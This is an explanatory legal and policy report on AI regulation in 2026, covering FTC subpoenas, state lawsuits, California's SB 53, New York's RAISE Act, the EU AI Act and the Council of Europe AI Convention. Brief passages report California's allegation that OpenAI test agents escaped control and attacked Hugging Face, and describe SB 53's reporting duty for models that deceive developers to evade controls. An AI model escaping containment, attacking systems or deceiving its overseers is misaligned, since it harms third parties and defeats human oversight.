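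The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News first reported the inquiry in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* and followed with *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* in October 2026. In *Scoop*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that the agency had sent each company a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena for gathering evidence before possible litigation. According to Curi's source, each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

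The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it may compare what the companies told customers with what they did, but this is an inference from the list of requested documents. The reported topics do not include the Seoul commitments. If the FTC finds deception, it usually first orders the company to stop, and it can seek penalties if the company violates the order. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC's statute.

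American states have gone further and filed lawsuits. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when AI agents it was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Consumer law suits this claim better than it would suit a missed deadline, because the alleged assurance was about what OpenAI was already doing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

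California has a precedent for this approach. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), its Supreme Court allowed a campaigner to sue Nike over public statements defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated the statements as commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is misleading, even though Nike had made them in a public debate and not only in advertisements. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the statements were false. State law now bars such suits by private claimants who have not lost money or property, which would exclude most people whose only complaint is a broken safety pledge.

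Other states have made deception claims about harm to users. Florida's ten-count lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes claims under the state's deceptive trade practices law and a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over alleged harm to minors, using a consumer protection case against Meta as their model.

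None of these lawsuits makes a summit text enforceable. Consumer law punishes misleading statements, and a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. A company can also openly withdraw a pledge, as several have done with their pledges to pause. A legislature that wants companies to publish and follow a safety framework has to require them to do so by law.

### From promises to statutes

California did so in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it then amended to match California's law more closely. The European Union's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet them. The table compares these laws with the Seoul commitments.

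| | Seoul commitments | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The 20 companies that signed | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
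| Assessing risk | Before release and, as appropriate, in training | As the company's framework describes, including for internal use | Similar to California | A direct duty to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks |
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own | The framework must explain the company's thresholds | Similar to California | Under the Code, the company defines risk levels and what it will accept |
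| Safety framework | Publish by February 2025 | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where needed |
| Unsafe models | Do not develop or deploy | No general ban | No general ban | Under the Code, do not proceed if the risk is unacceptable; the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
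| Outside testers | Explain their role, if any | Disclose how far they took part | Similar to California | Required by the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | None | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
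| Position in late 2026 | Voluntary | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since 2 August 2026 |

The two state laws mainly make companies write down their own rules and then obey them. A large developer in California that ignores its framework can face a fine, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the weaknesses they found in the 12 frameworks now matter legally as well. SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its framework, and a prosecutor can enforce this rule without showing that consumers were misled.

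SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model, and the report must describe the role of outside evaluators. Under that rule, the three-week delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a violation. But the statute does not count a release to third parties as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still argue that an "experimental" release is exempt, although the argument would be weak for a model open to everyone.

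California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the incidents that companies must report under the law involve death, physical injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls, unless it does so during an evaluation. The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The attorney general has since backed a bill to tighten the rules, according to *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (CBS News).

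The EU's rules go further because some duties apply regardless of what a company has promised. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet the same duties. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability on the EU market or withdraw it, a power that neither American law gives its enforcer.

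It is uncertain how firmly the Commission will use these powers. They have applied only since August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the analyst Anton Leicht's view that the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing the Act and that enforcement against leading developers is politically fragile. A fine of 3% of turnover would matter far more to a large AI company than California's $1 million, but only if the Commission is willing to impose it.

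### How much did the laws owe to the summits?

These laws clearly resemble the Seoul commitments, but the evidence that the commitments influenced them is uneven. The AI Act cannot have taken its duties from Seoul, because negotiators had settled its text months before the companies announced their promises on 21 May 2024, the same day EU ministers gave the Act final approval. The Code of Practice came afterwards and, like the Seoul commitments, relies on company safety frameworks, so influence there is plausible but not proven.

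There is better evidence that voluntary practice influenced California's law. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough to protect the public. Several companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the finding is clearer evidence of the frameworks' influence than of the summit's.

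*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces SB 53's approach to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, a study by experts whom the governor had asked for advice. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices, and public bodies get the means to check them. *Trust but Verify* also says that SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

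Companies show early signs of responding to these laws. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests the deadlines prompted at least some of this work, though the companies may also have revised their frameworks because their models had become more capable. The frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who can stop a release.

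California, New York and the EU all acted without a treaty obliging them to. Other legislatures could do the same, but few have. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no leading AI developer, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none required the developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. Federal efforts to override state laws could also undo those in California and New York.

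## What does the Council of Europe's AI Convention require of states?

A state that ratifies the AI Convention must take measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also provide remedies for people whose rights AI violates, and give an independent body the power to check its compliance. Unlike the summit declarations, the convention uses the word "shall". Nearly all its duties begin with "Each Party shall", but the wording that follows is often much weaker.

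The convention places duties on governments, so a company cannot breach it. A person who wants a company to change its conduct has to rely on whatever law or policy her government adopts to implement the convention.

The Council of Europe (2024) published the treaty's 36 articles in English and French, with an Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) in which the drafters comment on each article. By its own terms, the report is not an authoritative interpretation, though it "may facilitate the understanding" of the treaty. Lawyers have little else to help them interpret the treaty, because the states kept their negotiating positions confidential. Since 1965 the organisation has published reports that explain its treaties without revealing who argued for what. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the report can serve as supplementary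 evidence of the treaty's meaning under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because the states negotiated and adopted the two texts together.

The drafters also list the Bletchley Declaration among the political declarations that inspired the negotiations, but they do not say which parts of it they used.

### The general duties

Article 1(2) obliges each Party to "adopt or maintain" laws, administrative steps or other suitable measures to carry out the treaty. Because the text says "maintain", a state can rely on its existing data protection or discrimination laws if they already cover AI, and pass nothing new. The measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how likely the harm is, so a state may do much less about spam filters than about software that advises judges on bail.

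The treaty takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The duties apply from a system's design to its retirement if it could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Article 4 requires each Party to have measures to ensure that these activities are consistent with its existing human rights obligations. Article 5, on democracy, requires measures that seek to stop people from using AI to undermine institutions such as independent courts, and to protect public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The drafters mention cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and action against disinformation as examples.

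The Explanatory Report states in paragraph 13 that no provision is "intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". If an AI system rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, she has the same right to equal treatment before and after her country ratifies. Ratification adds a duty, owed to the other Parties, to have measures that make this right effective when software is involved in the decision.

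### The principles in Articles 6 to 13

Article 6 tells each Party to carry out the principles in a way that suits its own legal system, and the next seven articles set them out:

- **Dignity and autonomy (Article 7).** The drafters say that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points".
- **Transparency and oversight (Article 8).** This includes ways to identify AI-generated content, such as labels and watermarks. In sensitive fields such as immigration, transparency could mean giving people a list of the factors a system considered.
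- **Accountability (Article 9).** Someone must be answerable for harm, for example under civil or criminal liability rules.
- **Equality (Article 10).** A Party must uphold existing discrimination law, and it also undertakes to adopt or maintain measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities", which the drafters take to include structural and historical ones.
- **Privacy (Article 11).** People's personal data must have effective safeguards under the laws that already apply.
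- **Reliability (Article 12).** Technical standards and security requirements are the main tools.
- **Safe innovation (Article 13).** Governments may set up controlled environments, often called regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test systems under a regulator's supervision.

The drafters deliberately kept the principles general, assuming that each state's human rights law would supply the detail. Stoyanova doubts that it can do so yet. When she wrote, the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the Council of Europe's member states, had not decided a case about harm from an AI system. The closest cases concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition.

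### Remedies and safeguards

Articles 14 and 15 are the most useful to an individual. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to score benefit claims for signs of fraud, and an official stops a woman's payments after seeing a high score. If the system could significantly affect human rights, Article 14 requires the state to take measures to ensure that the system and its use are documented, and that this information goes to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to her. If the system made or "substantially informed" the decision, the information she receives must be enough for her to contest it. She must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. Whether she could rely on Article 14 directly in court depends on her country's constitution and how precisely the article is worded.

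Under Article 15(1), a Party must ensure that people have effective procedural safeguards where AI "significantly impacts upon" their human rights. The drafters' example is human review of a decision, before or after it takes effect.

Each state decides for itself what counts as a significant effect and when a system has substantially informed a decision. In the welfare case, the government could argue that the official made his own decision and the score was only one factor in it. Stoyanova objects that these thresholds create two tiers of harm, which human rights law does not normally do, since it entitles a person to a remedy even for a minor violation, though the procedure may be simpler.

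Her objection to the drafting is sound, but the practical loss is smaller than it looks. Under Article 21, the treaty does not limit existing rights, so the woman keeps any remedy she had under older treaties or national law. The threshold is also absent from the general duty to provide remedies and from the clause on complaints, and it mainly limits the new duties on information and safeguards. Those duties still matter, because a person who can't find out how a system treated her will struggle to use the remedy she already has.

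Article 15(2) is weaker. A Party must "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The drafters expect this to cover chatbots on government websites, but did not mean it to cover police work that would fail if people were told about the AI, or cases where the use of AI is obvious.

### Risk management and bans

Article 16 requires states to have measures that identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI. These measures must apply repeatedly throughout a system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and require tests before first use and after significant changes. A government can do some of this itself by sorting systems into risk categories, or it can require developers and users to assess their own systems.

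The Council of Europe offers a voluntary method for these assessments, HUDERIA, which it developed with Britain's Alan Turing Institute. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that any state can use it, even if it has not signed the treaty, and that people from 30 countries attended a training session in June 2025.

The treaty does not ban any use of AI, but Article 16(4) requires each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A Party may conclude that no use is incompatible, or choose a milder measure for those that are.

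### How strong is each duty?

The convention uses a range of verbs, and the choice of verb affects what would count as a breach by a state. No court has interpreted the treaty, so the right-hand column gives the natural reading of the words.

| Wording | Where it appears | What a Party has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "shall ensure" | Safeguards for people whom AI significantly affects (15(1)); independence and powers of oversight bodies (26(2)) | Achieve the result |
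| "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | Human rights (4), transparency (8), accountability (9), privacy (11) and, with conditions, remedies (14) | Have measures that can achieve the result |
| "shall adopt or maintain measures that seek to ensure" | Democratic institutions (5(1)); response to harm (16(3)) | Have measures that aim at the result |
| "shall seek to ensure" | Notice that a person is dealing with AI (15(2)); public consultation (19) | Make a genuine effort |
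| "shall assess the need for" | Moratoria and bans (16(4)) | Consider the question |
| "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote" | Reliability (12) | Do what it judges suitable |
| "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | Controlled test environments (13) | Nothing binding |

Article 14 requires a Party to provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and in a way consistent with its domestic legal system. A state that has ratified few human rights treaties therefore promises less under the article than one that has ratified many.

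### National security, defence and research

The treaty does not cover national defence, which is also outside the Council of Europe's mandate. A Party also "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. According to the drafters, ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. The treaty can therefore apply to a city police force's use of facial recognition software but not to an intelligence agency's use of the same software. The scope of the exemption depends largely on what a government chooses to call national security, because the treaty gives nobody else the power to decide.

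The treaty also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A closed laboratory experiment is exempt, but a test in which unreleased AI agents reach the internet and break into systems holding personal data probably would not be. The drafters expect a system, including its design, to comply in principle with the treaty once its developer makes it available.

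### What must a Party do about companies?

Under Article 3(1)(a), a Party must apply the treaty in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. Under Article 3(1)(b), it must "address risks and impacts" from all other private AI activity in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose.

For this second group, each Party can either apply the treaty's main duties, in Chapters II to VI, to companies' activities or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can amend the declaration at any time.

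Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register, showed three such declarations among 20 signatories in June 2026. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the main duties to private actors. The European Union made the same choice and will implement it through its AI Act. Ukraine, which signed on 15 May 2025, instead declared that it "shall take other appropriate measures" consistent with the treaty's object and purpose.

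Ukraine's declaration repeats the treaty's wording and names no law, regulator or programme. That seems to be enough, since Article 3 only requires a Party to specify which of the two routes it will take. But Ukrainian companies and other governments cannot learn from the declaration what Ukraine intends to do. The remaining signatories do not have to choose a route until they ratify.

### Can a Party comply without passing a law?

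A Party can largely comply with the convention without legislating. Paragraph 20 of the Explanatory Report lists the measures a Party may use, which include legislation, guidance, circulars, internal procedures, case law, industry agreements that support self-regulation and "non-legally binding measures". The report also states that appropriate administrative measures can satisfy any reference to "measures" in the treaty. Parties have a binding duty to address risks from companies, and merely acknowledging those risks is not enough, but paragraph 29 allows them to perform the duty through "administrative and voluntary measures".

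A government could cite voluntary company promises, like those made in Seoul, as part of how it carries out the Convention. It would have to show that the promises address risks to human rights. The Seoul commitments would be poor evidence of this because they concern severe risks from frontier models and several companies missed the deadline for their main promise.

The choice of measure matters most to the people affected. A circular may set out how officials should use a system without giving anyone a claim in court if officials ignore it. One state could comply by issuing such guidance, while another could comply by passing a statute that people can enforce.

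The freedom to choose has two limits. First, paragraph 38 of the report lets states choose their means "provided that the result is in conformity" with their human rights obligations, which the report calls an obligation of result. If a government's guidance failed to stop discrimination by its own agencies, the government could not defend itself by pointing to the guidance.

Stoyanova finds this paragraph confusing. If the required result is that AI never causes harm, the label "obligation of result" is wrong, because under human rights law a state's responsibility for harm by a private party depends on what the state knew and whether it took reasonable steps. If the required result is only that the state regulates AI in some way, the label adds little, since the state still decides how. She infers that the drafters were unsure or could not agree how demanding the duties should be. Her criticism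 is strongest for harm caused by companies. When a public authority violates someone's rights, an obligation of result makes more sense, although the older human rights treaties already impose it.

Article 26 sets a firmer limit by requiring each Party to "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms" to oversee compliance. The Party must ensure that these mechanisms work independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. It can give the task to an existing body, such as a data protection authority, but not to an office without staff or powers. This is one of the few duties that an outsider could check by reading a state's budget and laws.

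Article 26's oversight requirement also has gaps. The drafters explain independence as sufficient distance from the executive and the legislature, and they accept that the overseer may sit inside a government body. They do not mention distance from AI companies. Stoyanova considers this omission a problem because companies influence the technical standards in this field. Article 26 also does not require the overseer to be able to hear complaints or impose penalties. By contrast, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, as revised in 2018, gives national authorities the power to issue decisions on violations and impose administrative sanctions.

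### Who supervises the Parties?

The Parties to the AI Convention supervise one another through a Conference of the Parties, made up of their representatives. Under Article 23, the Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty, propose amendments and hold public hearings. Its recommendations are not binding, though the drafters say that Parties should take them into account in good faith. The Secretary General must convene the Conference if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, requests it, but the treaty sets no timetable for meetings. No international court has automatic jurisdiction over the Convention, and the treaty gives individuals no body to complain to.

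Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to address AI activities by public authorities and private companies. The Conference will decide the format of these reports, so the first Parties will have a large influence on how much later ones must disclose. According to Hoxtell, demanding reporting requirements would make the treaty more effective but might deter states from joining.

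Article 29 requires Parties to settle disputes about the treaty by negotiation or "any other peaceful means of their choice". They can use a court or an arbitrator only if both agree. A Party that believes another is ignoring the treaty can raise the matter at the Conference of the Parties, which can only help them reach a friendly settlement.

Article 33 lets federal states make a reservation, because their central governments may lack the power to legislate on some subjects. The treaty permits no other reservations. It still applies to the central government, which must send the relevant provisions to its regions with a favourable opinion and encourage them to act. A region with no constitutional duty to legislate can still refuse.

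A Party can leave at any time under Article 35 by notifying the Secretary General. Its withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so a state that gave notice on 10 March would cease to be a Party on 1 July. Strengthening the treaty is much harder, because an amendment takes effect only when every Party has accepted it. The drafters expected major changes to come through separate protocols instead.

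### How the negotiators arrived at this text

The Committee of Ministers set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible. The committee's December 2020 study compared an ordinary convention, which would set more concrete duties and give people rights, with a framework convention of broad principles. According to Stoyanova, the study found that states would be more willing to join a framework convention, which would also avoid detailed rules that might be premature and rigid regulation that could obstruct innovation.

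A new committee negotiated the text between April 2022 and March 2024. The 46 member states took part, as did the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The early drafts were considerably stricter than the treaty that the Committee of Ministers adopted on 17 May 2024. The table is based on Stoyanova's comparison of the published drafts.

| Subject | First draft, June 2022 | Final text | When the main change came |
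|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Same scope for public and private actors | Each Party chooses how to address private risks | July 2023 |
| People affected by AI | Rights to see records, obtain human review and know they are dealing with AI | Duties on states to take measures | July 2023 |
| Government use | Needs a legal basis and a prior check that it is necessary and proportionate | General duty of consistency with human rights | Weakened in early 2023, removed in July 2023 |
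| Levels of risk | Significant and unacceptable levels, with bans in some cases | No levels; each Party assesses the need for bans | Early 2023 |
| National oversight | Supervisory authorities, with a procedure that could lead to a ban | Independent "mechanisms" | In stages during 2023 |

The duty to take measures according to risk changed less. The July 2023 draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), required each Party to "maintain and take" such measures "in its domestic legal system". The final wording is "adopt or maintain", which makes it clearer that existing measures can be enough.

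The records are confidential, so it is impossible to document who caused most of these changes. Hoxtell, of the Global Public Policy Institute, interviewed people about the negotiations and found that the United States and the European Commission dominated them. The two disagreed most sharply over whether the treaty should cover companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them by default and let states opt out, which fitted the AI Act the EU was then drafting. The United States would accept binding rules only on government use of AI, including use by contractors. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

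The Americans largely won, and each state can choose whether to apply the main duties to companies. In return, the Commission secured a requirement that each Party declare how it will deal with private risks. Every Party must address the risks that companies create, even if it chooses not to do so by the treaty's own standards. Hoxtell describes the result as an exemption for most private-sector activity, which goes further than the text.

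American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments such as China's could not join while keeping their security services exempt. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because the EU's member states had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act. The United States gave way, though civil society groups won the clause requiring exempt activities to respect international law.

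The EU had less to lose from a weak text than its opening position suggests. Its members would have to obey the AI Act anyway. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many member states cared more about attracting signatories than about strict wording. The Commission also slowed the talks until it received its mandate in November 2022, and they began in earnest only in the spring of 2023. By then, the committee's chair and secretariat had already prepared a revised draft that dropped the levels of risk. The argument over companies therefore probably does not explain that change, though it may have contributed to later ones.

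Civil society and industry had 68 representatives at the negotiations, but they could attend only the plenary meetings and had no place in the drafting group. Technology companies seem to have been comfortable with the text's direction. Hoxtell notes that their attendance dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft.

### Is the treaty too weak?

The Council of Europe's own parliamentarians criticised the text before its adoption. The legal affairs committee of the Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments, reviewed the finished draft in April 2024. In its report, *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024), the committee welcomed the treaty but called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole", since private firms develop and operate many AI systems. It also argued that the choice in Article 3 conflicts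 with the principle in European human rights law that states must protect people from abuses by private parties.

The committee proposed that the Assembly ask for amendments that would have removed the defence exemption, limited the national security exemption to what is necessary, required states to create mechanisms for bans, and given oversight bodies the power to investigate and act on complaints. None of these changes is in the final treaty. Two other proposals, on human review and the protection of whistleblowers, appear only as suggestions in the Explanatory Report. Ævarsdóttir, who attended several plenary meetings, writes that some final compromises on scope came too late for meaningful debate.

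Civil society groups such as AlgorithmWatch and Access Now made similar criticisms. According to Hoxtell, they warned that a treaty without enforceable rights could become a declaration of principles with little binding force, and that governments could use the national security exemption to cover abuses.

Stoyanova agrees that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but she argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak. She compares the AI Convention with the EU's AI Act, which places its strictest requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. Even a system that helps officials examine asylum claims can escape that classification under Article 6(3) of the Act if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or prepares material for a human assessment. A developer can argue about each of those terms. The AI Convention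 has no such list, and its general duties apply to any system within its scope that has the potential to interfere with human rights.

She is right that detailed rules create detailed exceptions. But the treaty's thresholds in Articles 14 and 15 are vague, as she also points out, and each Party interprets them without a regulator or court above it. A government that reads the AI Convention narrowly risks criticism at a conference of other governments, rather than the fine a company risks for misclassifying a system under the AI Act.

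Her other argument is more persuasive. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind states, often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. If the Court used the AI Convention's principles this way, a duty too general to enforce by itself could help to decide a case. For example, respect for individual autonomy might in some circumstances support a right to refuse a decision made by a machine, a right the negotiators left out of the treaty.

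## Why is the AI Convention not yet in force?

The AI Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force and has one, from the European Union, which ratified it on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch government's treaty register showed the same totals on 23 October. Even if four more governments had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027. Nobody had ratified it by the end of 2025, although some websites say it entered into force that year.

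Until it does, a signatory only has to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

### Five ratifications, three of them from member states

Article 30 of the AI Convention requires five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, to consent to be bound before the treaty can enter into force. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the three months would end on 10 April and the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

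The EU counts as one of the five required signatories, but not as one of the three that must be Council of Europe member states. If Canada, Japan, Norway and Switzerland all ratified, the treaty would have five ratifications but still not enter into force, because only Norway and Switzerland are member states.

The EU also joined without its member states. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that "only the Union should become a party to the Convention". This is because EU law gives the Union sole power to conclude treaties that may affect its common rules, and this treaty overlaps heavily with the AI Act. The European Commission had argued for an "EU only" agreement a year earlier, in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025).

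That decision removes 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states from the count, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. None of the 27 has signed. The three member states must therefore come from the other 19, all of which have signed except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey.

| Signatories | Number | Count towards the five? | Count towards the three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (ratified) | 1 | Yes | No |
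| Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Ukraine | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Andorra, Armenia, San Marino, Switzerland, United Kingdom | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | 5 | Yes | No |

EU governments have left open the option of member states joining the treaty alongside the Union. They want the Union to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. If the other Parties refuse, the Commission should propose that the member states be allowed to join as well. But the Conference will settle its voting rules only in the 12 months after the treaty enters into force, so this fallback can't supply any of the ratifications still needed to reach that point.

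Two years without entering into force is not unusual for a treaty of this kind. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention also needed five ratifications, three of them from member states. It opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect 31 months later, in July 2004. The first five states to ratify it were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. All but Albania now belong to the EU, whose decision means they no longer count toward the AI Convention's threshold. To match the cybercrime convention's pace, the AI Convention would have to take effect by April 2027, which looks unlikely.

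### Switzerland wants to change its law first

Switzerland has published the clearest plan of any signatory outside the EU. On 12 February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, announced that it would ratify the convention and make the necessary changes to Swiss law, according to its press release, *AI regulation* (2025). Minister Albert Rösti signed it in Strasbourg six weeks later.

The changes are needed because Switzerland has no general law on AI. Swiss law has to add, for example, transparency duties and assessments of an AI system's risks and impact, according to Mondaq's *No Swiss AI Act*. The government wants to amend sector-specific laws where it can, and to write general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It does not plan a Swiss version of the EU's AI Act. Lara Burkhalter of the Bern University of Applied Sciences notes in *Rechtliche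 Aspekte von KI* that the treaty applies mainly to state bodies, which also limits how much the bill has to cover.

On its page *Regulation of AI*, the Swiss Federal Chancellery promised a bill for public consultation by the end of 2026. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications now expects the consultation in spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 28 October 2026. The bill will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The justice ministry is drafting it with the communications and foreign ministries, and held a workshop with outside participants in October 2025.

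Officials have made faster progress on the voluntary half of the plan, which includes industry standards, guidelines and company pledges. In October 2026 the communications office released a survey of what each federal agency is doing about AI in its field and a guide to writing an AI code of conduct, with model clauses at three levels of detail. The treaty allows such measures, but they do not replace the bill, and the government has tied ratification to the bill.

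By law, the consultation normally lasts at least three months. The government then has to revise the text and send it to both chambers of parliament. If they approve it, opponents have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures and force a referendum. Ratification before 2028 would be quick for Switzerland, which signed the Council of Europe's revised data protection treaty in November 2019 and ratified it in September 2023, days after its new data protection act took effect.

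Legislation is the main cause of the Swiss delay, but politics could still affect what the bill contains. Rösti said in July 2026 that he favoured "minimal" international governance of AI, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). In October, members of parliament from all parties asked for more, urging the government to work for minimum standards on the risks of the most capable models. About 30 of the 246 members have also formed a group on AI, with support from the software company Salesforce and an association of AI users, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). The government will want to show progress when Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, but it will probably have a consultation draft at most by then.

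### The United Kingdom could move faster than it has

Britain signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against ratification in that period, the government must explain why it still wants to ratify, and another 21 sitting days begin. The Commons can block a treaty indefinitely by repeating this vote. An objection from the House of Lords only obliges the government to give its reasons.

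Twenty-one sitting days is a little over a month when Parliament is in session, so the procedure cannot explain a delay of more than two years. A government that wanted to ratify quickly could probably do so with little new law. British governments normally change the law before they ratify a treaty that requires it, but the AI Convention lets a Party rely on laws it already has, and Britain has statutes on data protection, equality and human rights, with regulators for the first two. Britain can also choose "other appropriate measures" for companies, an option it supported in the negotiations.

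The remaining explanations are a policy decision against ratification and low priority, and the evidence for each is indirect. When Britain signed, ministers said they would work with regulators, the devolved governments and local authorities to implement the treaty. Since then the government has put more emphasis on security and on using AI for economic growth. It renamed its AI Safety Institute and refused to sign the Paris summit statement. None of this amounts to a decision against ratification, and low priority seems the more likely explanation.

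### The United States has changed its policy

The Biden administration signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, four months before it left office. Ratification usually requires a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which is difficult to reach for any human rights treaty. In 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, short of two thirds, although supporters pointed out that it was modelled largely on American law.

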